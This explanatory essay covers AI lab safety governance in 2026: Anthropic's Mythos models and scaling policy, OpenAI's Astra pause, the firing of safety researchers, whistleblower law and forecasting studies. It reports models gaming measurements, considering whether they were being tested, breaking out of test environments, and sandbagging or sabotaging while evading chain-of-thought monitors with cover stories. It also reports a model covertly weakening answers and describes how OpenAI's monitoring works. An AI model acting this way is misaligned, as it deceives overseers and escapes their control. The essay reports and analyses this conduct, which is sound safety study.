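These tests were easier than many real attacks. The Firefox test left out some of the browser's defences, and the simulated company network had weak security and no defenders. The model could not complete a simulated attack on a network that runs industrial equipment, and it could not find a new way out of a sealed-off computer that testers had properly configured and updated. The outside testers concluded that the model could attack small, poorly defended company networks by itself. They expected it to do better with more time, so their results are a minimum estimate of its ability.

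Anthropic had firmer evidence than OpenAI had for GPT-2 in 2019, because software makers could check whether the reported flaws were real, whereas the harm feared from GPT-2 depended on whether readers would believe machine-written text. The public cannot check flaws that have not yet been fixed, but the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz gave a good reason in *Claude Mythos* to believe the company. Many of the world's largest technology and security firms had joined the programme, so an unfounded claim would soon have backfired.

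### A policy with no threshold for hacking

The Responsible Scaling Policy is Anthropic's voluntary policy on catastrophic risks. Its third version took effect on 24 February, the same day staff began using Mythos Preview. It sets four capability thresholds. Two cover help with chemical and biological weapons, one for known weapons and one for new ones. The third covers AI systems that could sabotage an organisation that relies on them, and the fourth covers the automation of research. None covers hacking, although OpenAI's framework has a threshold for it. In a footnote to the system card, Anthropic stated that its decision to withhold the model "does not stem from Responsible Scaling Policy requirements".

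Mowshowitz was alarmed that the policy had missed the most important risk, especially since Anthropic already knew about the model when it issued the policy's new version. He was somewhat reassured that the company had withheld the model anyway. In his view, safety depends on whether the company can be trusted to act sensibly, because the policy is unnecessary if it will and protects no one if it won't.

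Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) covers only the most severe harms, such as threats to human existence, and leaves other risks to other company documents. This scope may explain why the policy omits hacking, but it gives outsiders little reason to expect the same restraint next time. If Anthropic restricts a model for reasons outside the policy, it can lift the restriction without breaking the policy. Anthropic revised the policy four more times between April and July 2026 without adding a threshold for hacking.

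### Judgement in place of tests

Even where the policy has a threshold, Anthropic has had trouble telling whether a model has crossed it. When it introduced the policy's third version, Anthropic (2026) described a "zone of ambiguity" in biology. Its models passed most of the quick tests, so Anthropic could no longer use those tests to argue that the risk was low, but passing was not strong evidence that the risk was high. Laboratory trials took so long that more powerful models were available before the trials finished.

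Anthropic had the most difficulty with the threshold for automated research when assessing Mythos Preview. In April, it defined this threshold as AI compressing two years of AI progress into one. The company concluded that the model did not meet it, but with less confidence than for any earlier model. It acknowledged that its assessments "increasingly rely on subjective judgments rather than easy-to-interpret empirical results".

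Claude Mythos Preview had passed nearly all the automated tests that Anthropic once used to rule out this ability. The company therefore combined hundreds of benchmarks into one index and used it to measure how fast its models were improving. The recent rate was between 1.86 and 4.3 times the earlier one, depending on where the company divided the two periods. This could have meant that AI was already speeding up research. Anthropic interviewed the people involved and concluded that the faster improvement came from discoveries they had made without much help from AI. It could not publish the details without giving away its research, but it told outside reviewers more.

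Anthropic also asked technical staff how much more productive the model made them, and the average answer was about four times. It estimated that this would speed up overall progress by less than a factor of two, because researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. Doubling the pace would require a productivity gain roughly ten times larger. In a separate survey of 18 people, one thought the model could already replace a junior researcher, and four thought it had an even chance of doing so after three months' work on the software around it. Anthropic suspected that these numbers would fall if it discussed the answers with respondents, as they had for the previous model, but it didn't hold those discussions this time. Such discussions can clear up misunderstandings but can also push a minority towards the majority's view.

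The company relied most on the judgement of its Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member who carries out the policy. After talking to employees and watching how they worked, the officer concluded that the model was not close to replacing researchers, especially senior ones. Anthropic published some of the model's failures to illustrate this. In one, the model was trying to make a program faster and ran about 160 extra experiments, many on identical code, to get a lucky measurement.

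The officer may well have been right, but someone who disagreed would have had trouble saying where the reasoning went wrong. Anthropic itself said the basis for the judgement was hard to make "legible". In September, Cotra, who writes about risks from advanced AI, argued in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that nobody can develop safety standards that depend on opaque judgement. Cotra also thought it premature to talk of auditing companies' safety claims when there were no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control.

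### How a disagreement moves through the company

If a researcher at Anthropic believed that a new model had crossed the threshold for automated research and the colleagues assessing it disagreed, they would settle the matter while preparing a Risk Report, under the version of the policy that took effect on 8 July 2026. Anthropic publishes this assessment of overall risk every three to six months.

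Anthropic's experts assess the risk and write a draft. The company then asks other employees to comment on it and to look for weak methods, gaps in the analysis and missing evidence. It usually consults trusted outsiders too. The draft and the comments go to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who decide whether the assessment is good enough and what it means for training and releasing models. They then send their decision, the report and the internal comments to the board of directors and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees elect most of the board.

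The researcher's objection therefore reaches the people who supervise the chief executive, which OpenAI's framework does not guarantee. But it normally reaches them after the decision, and the policy does not require anyone to answer or publish it. Anthropic has published internal criticism before. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, October 2025) appeared with a review by two other employees and another by METR.

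The board and the trust must approve a Risk Report only if marginal risk plays a major part in the decision to proceed, for example if Anthropic acknowledges that AI systems like its own are dangerous but argues that competitors already have similar ones. If the executives instead conclude that the risk is low, they can proceed without this approval, even if most of the employees who commented disagreed.

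Outside review is similarly limited. It is compulsory only if Anthropic concludes that a model has crossed the threshold for automated research and if the public report leaves out information that readers need to assess the risk. The researcher in this example cannot trigger a review, because the company has concluded that the model is below the threshold, but the trust can ask for one at any time.

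Employees can also report possible breaches of the policy, anonymously if they wish. Anthropic promises to investigate promptly, protect them from retaliation and update the board every quarter. Complaints about the Responsible Scaling Officer must go to at least one board member. An employee could use this channel to report a skipped required step, but not to contest how the officer weighed the evidence, because the policy gives the officer that job. An employee who disagrees with the officer's judgment can only comment on the draft and hope that the executives, the board or the trust will take the comment seriously.

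### The disputed deadline

*Anthropic did not publish a "risk discussion" of Mythos when required* argued that the company had missed its own deadline. In February, Anthropic's policy required it to publish a discussion of how a model changed the risks whenever it publicly deployed one significantly more capable than those in its last Risk Report. It also had to publish a discussion within 30 days of determining that a model in internal use posed significant risks beyond those of its public models. Anthropic published the discussion of Mythos Preview on 7 April, 42 days after staff began using the model.

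The essay's stronger argument concerns the first rule. Some launch partners had used the model for several weeks before the announcement, and according to the system card, the rule applied to the restricted release in April. If that release counted as public deployment, it is hard to see why the partners' earlier access did not. One commenter replied that "public deployment" most naturally means that a member of the public can use the model, which was never true of Mythos Preview. The commenter suggested that someone might have copied the system card's wording from an earlier card or written it when the company still planned a general release. Another had lost patience with what they saw as Anthropic's pattern of implying a commitment and then retreating to a narrower reading when people complained.

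The essay concluded that the case was unclear under the second rule. The 30 days began only when Anthropic made its determination, and the policy set no deadline for that determination. The July version still neither sets one nor defines public deployment.

According to the essay, the delay itself probably mattered little, but a company that might one day need to halt its work under its own rules should be able to follow a checklist. The dispute also affects the complaints channel, because an employee cannot be sure that Anthropic has broken an ambiguous policy, and the Responsible Scaling Officer decides what the policy means.

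### Doubts about "best-aligned"

Anthropic called Mythos Preview the best-aligned model it had trained, meaning its behaviour came closest to what the company intended. It also thought the model probably posed the greatest alignment-related risk of any it had released. The company compared the model to an experienced mountain guide, who is more careful than a novice but may put clients in greater danger because they hire the guide for harder climbs.

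Mowshowitz collected objections to the word "aligned". The AI-safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky compared the model to a brilliant candidate in imperial China's civil-service examinations, who would write excellent essays on Confucian ethics whatever his private beliefs. In Yudkowsky's view, Anthropic could claim only new high scores on its own alignment tests. The system card gives this worry some support, because in about 29% of transcripts from the main behavioural tests, Anthropic found evidence that the model had privately considered whether it was being tested.

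After the early incidents, Anthropic changed the training, and the final version showed no equally severe misbehaviour. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute objected that this had removed a warning sign without revealing what caused the misbehaviour. If the cause is still there, the model might misbehave in a situation that the training didn't cover. Anthropic could partly answer this objection, because it had studied the model's internal activity as well as its behaviour and found no sign of lasting hidden goals. But it did not claim that its methods would work on much more advanced systems, and warned that they "could easily be inadequate" to prevent a catastrophe.

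Drake Thomas, who worked on the system card at Anthropic, replied publicly to Soares. He thought the card had been fairly clear that such methods would not be good enough for superhuman AI. His first drafts had been blunter, and with more time he would have pushed for somewhat different wording. He wanted readers to worry partly about the model's behaviour, but more about how many safety processes had failed in 2026. In its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), published with the system card, Anthropic admitted errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security, and conceded that the same standard of work would be insufficient for more capable models.

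Soares suggested a disclaimer that nobody knows what is going on inside the model, that its complex internal workings govern its behaviour in ways nobody understands, and that a modest change in its circumstances could plausibly change its behaviour radically. Thomas put his agreement with these three claims at 50%, 75% and 40% respectively, and said he disagreed with Soares about the substance and not just the wording. He also stressed that he had been only a small part of the editing. By his account, one employee's view became milder during the editing of a shared document, which readers of the finished card could not have known.

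### General release after 63 days

On 9 June, 63 days after announcing Mythos Preview, Anthropic released a model of the same class to the public. The model came in two forms, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic, 2026). Fable 5 was for general use and had extra safeguards to block high-risk work in areas such as biology and cybersecurity.

METR (2026) had tested Mythos 5 beforehand on 38 of its hardest software tasks, and the model generally did better than an early version of Mythos Preview. The tasks were too easy to show the limit of its abilities, although METR thought the model probably could not fully automate research projects lasting several weeks. The public therefore got a model at least comparable to the one Anthropic had withheld in April, but with filters.

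Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reported that the company was now confident in the new safeguards. The company also had a commercial reason to release the model, having filed confidentially for a stock-market listing just over a week earlier. The wait was shorter than the customary 90 days for repairing a single flaw, although some partners had started work before April. Whether defenders had finished mattered less if the filters held, but filters can fail unnoticed. In August, Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in its filters against chemical and biological misuse, according to the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

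One of Fable 5's safeguards caused an immediate row. When a user asked for help with advanced AI development, such as building systems to train large models, Fable 5 gave a deliberately weakened answer without telling the user. By contrast, it openly passed blocked requests about biology or hacking to a weaker model. Anthropic had disclosed the weakened answers in a paragraph of the 319-page system card and estimated that they would affect about 0.03% of traffic.

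Researchers who build open models objected, as did AI-safety experts who usually side with Anthropic. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called it appalling to lose access in such an underhand way. Jeremy Howard of fast.ai pointed out that Anthropic could still use its best model for AI research while sabotaging others who tried to do the same. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, thought the policy greatly strengthened the argument that AI companies use safety as an excuse for monopoly. Crootof had warned in 2019 about this kind of pretext.

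By the next day Anthropic had apologised and promised to make the limit visible. "We made the wrong tradeoff," a spokesperson told Goldman. The company kept the restriction, so the change addressed Lambert's complaint about secrecy better than Howard's about power. While the limit was hidden, a researcher who received a weakened answer might have concluded that the model was less capable than it was, or wasted time looking for a mistake in their own work.

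### Model 2

On 14 August Anthropic published its *Risk Report* (2026), which covered models in use as of 15 July, including one it called only "Model 2". Anthropic considered Model 2 slightly more capable overall than Mythos 5 and had no plans to release it. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*, employees used both models heavily for coding, independent computer work and generating data.

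Keeping Model 2 unreleased was probably not publication restraint. Anthropic told Axios that it routinely trains exploratory models it does not intend to release, and that Model 2 was one of them. It did not say that releasing the model would be dangerous. But early versions of Mythos Preview had shown that a model can also do harm inside the company that made it, and by November some of Anthropic's staff doubted that the company could safely release its strongest internal models.

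The policy requires Anthropic to assess some internal models, which is how the public learned that Model 2 existed. In the August report, the company raised its rating of the risk posed by misaligned models from "very low" to "low", citing recent security incidents. It kept its rating for automated research at "low" but was less confident in that rating because its most concrete tests could no longer measure improvements.

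### METR's reviews

In October, METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, by Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026). The reviewers worked only from the internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have redacted their review or blocked its publication. They said Anthropic did neither, and that its feedback led to minor changes but did not alter their conclusions.

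The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low, but their reasons differed from Anthropic's. Anthropic argued that its models probably lacked the skill to carry out harmful plans undetected, that training was unlikely to have given them severe hidden aims, and that its safeguards would probably stop much of the harm if the models tried to cause it. The reviewers, Jurkovic and colleagues, relied mainly on the models' limited capabilities. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

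This difference matters more for future models than for those of July 2026. If a model is safe because it isn't capable enough to do great harm, that argument weakens with each improvement, whereas an argument based on its training and safeguards might still apply to a stronger model. Anthropic and METR could therefore agree about one model and disagree about its successor, even if neither changed its mind about the evidence.

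The reviewers also saw examples of misbehaviour that Anthropic had left out of the public report, and these made them think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Someone who read only the public report would probably have been too confident in the monitoring.

METR had more information for its next review. From 15 October, six of its staff had nearly the same access to Anthropic's internal systems as the company's risk assessors, and Anthropic could not veto their risk analysis, according to Akinai's Japanese-language report *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (2026). Anthropic could still redact confidential information, but METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so.

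The new review concerned automated research, on which METR and Anthropic had already disagreed. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, which dealt with the February report, had found that Anthropic did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk was very low. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

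## Staff dissent over unreleased models, 2026

On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Nearly all the company's employees threatened to leave, and he was back within five days. Helen Toner, one of the four directors who voted to remove him, later said the board learned about the launch of ChatGPT from Twitter, and that Altman had several times given it inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. But the law firm WilmerHale, which reviewed the episode for OpenAI, concluded that the directors acted because they no longer trusted Altman, not because they were worried about product safety or the pace of development. Both accounts could be right, because a board can't supervise releases if it can't rely on what it hears about safety checks, even if no particular release has alarmed it.

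In 2024 the dissent came from staff. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in April and refused to sign an agreement not to criticise it, although he expected this to cost him his shares. Jan Leike, who co-led its research on controlling future superhuman systems, resigned in May and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". In June thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They asked AI companies to give up agreements that bar criticism, to let staff raise concerns anonymously with the board, regulators and an independent organisation, to tolerate open criticism, and not to punish people who go public after other channels have failed. They pointed out that ordinary whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report illegal conduct, and that few laws covered the dangers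 they had in mind.

### The government's request about GPT-5.6

In June 2026 two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* called this the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. A source told the outlet that officials had stepped in because GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" capability, comparable to the model Anthropic had withheld in April. President Trump had signed an executive order earlier that month to set up a voluntary process for testing such models, but officials were still working out the details.

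OpenAI complied but objected, much as Fermi had in 1939. Altman told employees in a memo that he hoped to release the model more widely a couple of weeks later, and that the arrangement was "not our preferred long term model". In a public statement quoted in *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here’s Why You Can’t Use Them*, the company argued that such a process keeps the best tools from the people who defend computer systems, among others. It is unclear how free OpenAI was to refuse. Anthropic had just revoked access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 over a Commerce Department directive, so OpenAI had reason to treat a request as more than optional.

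### OpenAI pauses work on Astra

Two months later, OpenAI slowed development of a model called Astra under its own rules. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical threshold for hacking. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires safeguards for a Critical model during development, "irrespective of deployment plans", so the rule would have applied even if OpenAI had not planned to release Astra.

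OpenAI also had reason to slow down because some of its unreleased models had broken into Hugging Face during testing in July. Astra was not involved, but the incident showed that OpenAI's research systems could not reliably contain its models. OpenAI immediately stopped running its leading models in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that reached the internet, then decided job by job what could resume. It also paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and error with rewards) for two weeks on the models it planned to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold while staff did smaller ones. On 18 August many Astra jobs were still waiting to move to more secure systems, and OpenAI was moving safety research first.

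Anthropic had said a few days earlier that it did not need to pause if it followed the safeguards in its August Risk Report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*. Each company was judging its own models, so they weren't necessarily disagreeing about the same evidence. Altman said that OpenAI's unreleased models showed "various degrees of misalignment", meaning that they sometimes acted against the company's intentions, so OpenAI may have had more reason for concern.

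Toner welcomed the pause but argued that a developer should take as long as it needs to meet reasonable safety standards, rather than wait for a fixed period. Andrew Freedman of Fathom, an AI safety non-profit, thought that even more of OpenAI's researchers would have left without the pause. Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, and several other senior people who had worked on safety or ethics had recently left. Axios did not report why, so their departures are weak evidence of dissent. Anthony Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute, thought a temporary pause by one company was not enough. In Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks*, he called on governments to stop the development of superhuman autonomous systems.

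By 1 September OpenAI had concluded that Astra did meet the Critical threshold. Given suitable tools and access, it could find new vulnerabilities in a wide range of well-defended systems and work out how to attack them, largely on its own. It scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of writing working attacks, according to *OpenAI prepares Astra with restricted access to advanced cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI began to release Astra two days later, 27 days after the first announcement. Businesses got it first so they could repair their systems, according to Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026). OpenAI limited access to the strongest hacking abilities and acknowledged that this would also block some legitimate defensive work, Axios reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026).

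OpenAI released the model just after confirming its fears about it. The framework allows the release of even a Critical model once OpenAI's leaders, advised by the Safety Advisory Group, judge its safeguards adequate.

Their evidence was mixed. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as the previous model. However, Astra was also less likely to reveal incriminating plans in its chain of thought, the written reasoning that OpenAI's monitors read. When testers told it to evade those monitors, it could deliberately do badly on a test, and sometimes carry out sabotage, without being detected. OpenAI stressed that the model did this under instruction. Employees could still draw opposite conclusions from the report, because the model misbehaved less but its misbehaviour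 had become harder to see.

### The dismissal of three researchers

On 12 September Altman called it "a great idea" to give independent evaluators the kind of access that employees have. Later that month Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, signed a White House accord in which AI companies promised, among other things, to work with an outside auditor or evaluator. *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, Turner and Scorah, 2026) reports that two days after the signing OpenAI fired three safety researchers: Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. By 2 October the press was reporting that some material might have gone to an outside AI-safety organisation (Tech Times UK, *OpenAI Fires Three Researchers Over Alleged Sharing of Sensitive Information*, 2026).

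OpenAI publicly explained the dismissals on 9 October, after the three researchers had posted a letter to its safety oversight groups. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), an Associated Press story, quotes the company as saying an investigation had found "they violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". OpenAI called this a breach of trust and denied that the dismissals were about safety or speaking out, but it did not describe what any of the three had done.

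The researchers gave more detail about their cases. Korbak had been a contact for METR, the evaluator OpenAI brought in to investigate the Hugging Face break-in. He was told that the problem was how he had communicated with METR, and replied that talking to METR was his job. Balesni had worked on an agreement between companies to keep AI reasoning readable, and said he had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it. He said OpenAI told him it no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. Wang said she had accidentally opened an executive's email, which an IT error had made available to her, and had reported this within minutes.

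These accounts don't directly contradict OpenAI's. An employee assigned to brief an evaluator can still send it something that company rules forbid, and a company may consider that misconduct regardless of its views on safety. Balesni went further, writing that he believed OpenAI had fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. The public evidence can't establish this. OpenAI could strengthen its case by naming the rules and describing the breaches in general terms, without revealing secrets. Koch and his co-authors help whistleblowers and openly criticize OpenAI, but the contrast they draw between its promise to evaluators and its treatment of people who talked to those evaluators doesn't depend on their motives.

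None of the three is known to have lost a job for opposing the release of a particular model. Their cases involved the earlier question of whether outsiders learn enough about an unreleased model to form an opinion on it.

### What employees told Axios in November

On 24 November Mills reported that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies' strongest internal models could be released safely. The story draws on more than two dozen people familiar with the debates, and the critics among them are unnamed. Some work outside both companies, and alarmed people may be more willing to talk to a reporter, so the story can't show what share of the staff agrees. But in their replies, the companies did not deny that the debates were happening. Anthropic's alignment lead had written publicly in September that development was "quickly becoming too fast for us to keep safe".

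Two technical problems worried the people Mills interviewed. Models trained by reinforcement learning get better at cheating to earn rewards, which can include getting around safety rules. The most advanced models also write down less of their reasoning, and some have produced a harmless-looking "cover story" for the monitors. One researcher expected smarter-than-human models to trick people.

Those who think these problems can be fixed would presumably keep releasing models once the safeguards are ready. Their best argument is that defenders need strong models and that other developers will soon have similar ones. If a company never releases its strongest model, most defenders will be without it when attackers get models that are just as strong. But this argument depends on safeguards that work, and Astra had just become harder to monitor.

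Others would keep the strongest models inside the companies. This would deny them to criminals, and the public could still benefit from what the models produce. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, and nobody outside needed access to the model to read the proof. But a few companies would have abilities that nobody else could use or examine, and a company with exclusive use of the best model would have a commercial reason to exaggerate the danger.

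One compromise is for a company to sell narrow products, which would give customers access for particular kinds of work, such as mathematics, science or business tasks, without offering the general model behind them. This works best where customers can check what they receive. A computer can verify a mathematical proof line by line, so it doesn't matter much whether the model that wrote it is trustworthy. A proposed drug or a long computer program is harder to check. A narrow product for biologists could also still help someone make a weapon, and the company would keep running the full model internally.

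People who want to stop training new models argue that the danger arises before anyone decides whether to release a model. If a model can deceive its testers, its developer may not find out that it is too dangerous until after building it, and perhaps not even then. The usual objection is that a company that stops alone loses its influence while its rivals carry on. Aguirre answers that governments should stop everyone, which would require them to agree with one another and detect secret training.

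These disagreements are partly about facts. An employee who wanted a halt might support a release if convinced that monitoring would work on the next model. But employees also told Mills that they feared executives would put profits ahead of safety, and a better monitor would not remove that worry.

### Whether a model is safer inside the company

An Anthropic spokesperson replied to Mills that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe. The spokesperson added that the company's responsibility begins in training and includes its own use of models, and that Anthropic had delayed the early training of a recent model to improve security.

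Restricting a model to internal use reduces the risk that outsiders will misuse it, but does little to stop the model from acting against instructions. Unreleased models broke into Hugging Face, and early versions of Mythos Preview caused damage while only Anthropic's staff and testers were using them. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a similar case involving a model built for long tasks. A limited group of staff used it and saw kinds of failure that the company's tests had missed, so OpenAI suspended their access while it wrote new tests.

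A company may also use an unreleased model heavily. If the model does something seriously wrong in one of every 100,000 sessions, and employees and automated systems run two million sessions a month, the company should expect about 20 such events a month before any release. Public release would add many more sessions, but internal sessions may matter more because they can give the model access to the company's code, its training systems and perhaps the model's successor.

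Anthropic's point is therefore sound, but it doesn't make releasing the model acceptable. If a model is unsafe to run inside the company, releasing it adds the danger of misuse by strangers. The point supports controlling internal use more tightly or not building the model. It also means that outside review tied to releases comes too late. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) tried another approach. Participating companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models and answered questions about how they used and monitored AI. METR plans to repeat the exercise periodically, whatever the companies release. Each company could decide which of its confidential information METR published.

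### OpenAI's new safety requirements

An OpenAI spokesperson told Mills that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. OpenAI set out the first of them on 18 August. Code written by a model must run in a more strongly isolated environment, and breaking into one service should not be enough to reach the internet or other internal networks.

OpenAI also expanded its monitoring. Detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token, or fragment of text, and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators, which examine the model's actions and any available reasoning. OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes. If the system finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. If they can't establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, they are expected to pause the activity. The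 monitoring covers training and tests that involve tools, for every model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, and all use of Astra with tools. It adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the activity it covers.

The pause rule settles one kind of disagreement in advance, because a team that is still uncertain after half an hour has to stop. The rule helps only if the system detects something, so Astra's ability to evade monitors matters. OpenAI has also introduced an alignment test that can block a model's internal use, similar to Anthropic's 24-hour review of Mythos Preview.

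OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, argues that developers should have to document their safety reasoning before continuing any large reinforcement-learning run. Ideally, this documentation would be a safety case, a structured, evidence-based argument like those used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI calls this "an aspirational north star", and was still writing the framework that would make it a rule. By 18 November, OpenAI was monitoring all internal use of models with tools, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026).

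These documents give much more detail about what staff must do when a monitor raises an alarm than about what happens when an employee raises one.

### What a dissenter can do

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, provides some of the protection requested in the 2024 letter. It covers employees of frontier AI developers whose work includes assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. To be protected, they must have reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the act, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. The act defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do over $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The definition includes risks from a developer's internal use of a model as well as from its release.

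The law protects the employee only if the report goes to someone with authority over them, a colleague with the authority to investigate or correct the problem, the state attorney general, or a federal authority. If the employee shows that the report contributed to the company's decision to punish them, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way without the report.

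An employee who doubts a model's safety will usually comment internally first, for instance on a draft assessment. SB 53 protects a warning to a manager if it meets the test above, but many disputes about models don't meet it. A researcher who thinks colleagues chose a poor benchmark or trusted a monitor too much may be right and still have no grounds to allege a catastrophic danger.

If comments have no effect, the employee can make a formal report. SB 53 requires the largest developers to provide an anonymous channel, send monthly updates to the person who made the report, and pass reports to officers and directors at least quarterly. Anthropic had already promised such a channel in its policy. Anonymity may not last long in a small team, where the details of a complaint can identify the person who made it.

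The employee can next go to the board, whose directors probably count as people with authority over the employee, though SB 53 does not name them. Since 2024, a committee of OpenAI's board has had the authority to delay launches over safety concerns (Peters, *OpenAI is launching an 'independent' safety board*). But almost all the directors of the non-profit foundation that controls OpenAI also sit on the board of the business. *OpenAI Report Card* (2026), a campaign document, counts only two exceptions among eleven, one of them Paul Christiano, an AI-safety researcher appointed in September 2026. The events of 2023 also suggest that a board can have the legal power to overrule a chief executive but be unable to use it if the staff threaten to leave.

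Employees have less protection when they report a danger to an outside evaluator such as METR than when they report it to the attorney general, because evaluators are not on SB 53's list. The October dismissals show that a company can treat contact with an evaluator as a breach of trust even when the contact is part of an employee's job. They don't show that OpenAI meant to suppress a warning. But employees who don't know what Korbak did wrong can't tell how to avoid doing it too, so their safest course is to say less.

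The evaluator may also be unable to publish what it hears. METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve its post. In November OpenAI agreed to let staff from four organisations work inside the company. One of them, Apollo Research, will send six people for four months to examine whether models could covertly work against their developers. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the terms of Apollo's agreement. OpenAI can't demand cuts merely because a finding is unfavourable, but Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may disclose the refusal.

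That rule protects OpenAI from rumours and mistakes. It also means an employee's word alone cannot get a concern into the report, so a dissenter would do better to tell the assessors which records to ask for. Mowshowitz thought OpenAI had chosen good partners but had not given them the employee-level access Altman promised, and many safety researchers agreed, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

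The law gives the most protection to employees who go to a regulator. SB 53 forbids contracts that prevent a covered employee from making a protected report to the attorney general or a federal authority. Since Anthropic is now a listed company, its employees also have federal protection if they report that it is misleading shareholders. The attorney general can seek fines of up to $1 million for each violation of SB 53, but the act gives nobody the power to block a release. A dissenter who wants to stop a model's release might therefore win a retaliation case after the model is already public.

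Finally, the employee can resign. People who leave no longer have to fear dismissal, but they lose access to the evidence and are still bound by confidentiality agreements. After the outcry of 2024, OpenAI released most former employees from their agreements not to criticise it, which makes it easier to give an opinion in public but not to reveal what a model did in a test. The signatories of the 2024 letter wanted protection for people who go to the press after every other channel has failed, but SB 53 does not provide it. The prospect of resignations may influence a company more than the resignations themselves. If Freedman was right that more researchers would have left OpenAI without the August pause, the people who stayed may have had more influence over Astra than those who had already left.

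## Experiments on why informed people disagree

Colleagues at the same company can read the same test results and still disagree about releasing a model. They may have misunderstood each other, expect different things from the next few years, or trust different kinds of argument. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), a non-profit that studies prediction, has tried to find out which of these explains the much larger disagreement over whether AI will wipe out humanity.

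### The tournament of 2022

From June to October 2022, FRI ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 people estimated the chances of various disasters. Eighty were superforecasters, generalists with a record of unusually accurate predictions, and 89 were experts, many of them on particular dangers such as AI or nuclear war. Participants worked in teams and could win money. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, the organisers hoped that the experts' knowledge and the superforecasters' skill would produce estimates both groups could accept. But the median AI expert still gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, compared with 0.38% for the median superforecaster.

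Some readers blamed the format, since participants had a dozen other questions to answer and many of the superforecasters might never have heard a good case for worrying about AI. FRI therefore ran a second, smaller study to give the arguments a better chance of persuading people.

### Eight weeks of argument

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, March 2024) describes an "adversarial collaboration", in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. The researchers recruited 11 sceptics from the tournament, nine of them superforecasters, who had put the risk of extinction from AI below 1%. Another 11 participants were worried about AI, and most were safety researchers or generalists who knew the subject well. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the study, had suggested several of them.

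The 22 participants worked through April and May 2023. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. They argued on a private forum. Every two weeks, each participant also had a call with someone from the other side, in which both had to summarise the other's view. They also forecast whether AI would cause an "existential catastrophe" by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse from which civilisation would not recover for a million years.

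| Group | Median before | Median after | Mean before | Mean after | Range after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.54% | 0.46% | 0.0001% to 2% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 28.4% | 23.8% | 2.4% to 55% |

Six of the concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised theirs, but the arguments explain little of the change. Three of the six said they had changed their minds because politicians and the public were taking AI more seriously after the release of GPT-4, which coincided with the study. Only one gave a reason that sounds like it came from the debate, a better understanding of how often other species had died out after humans appeared.

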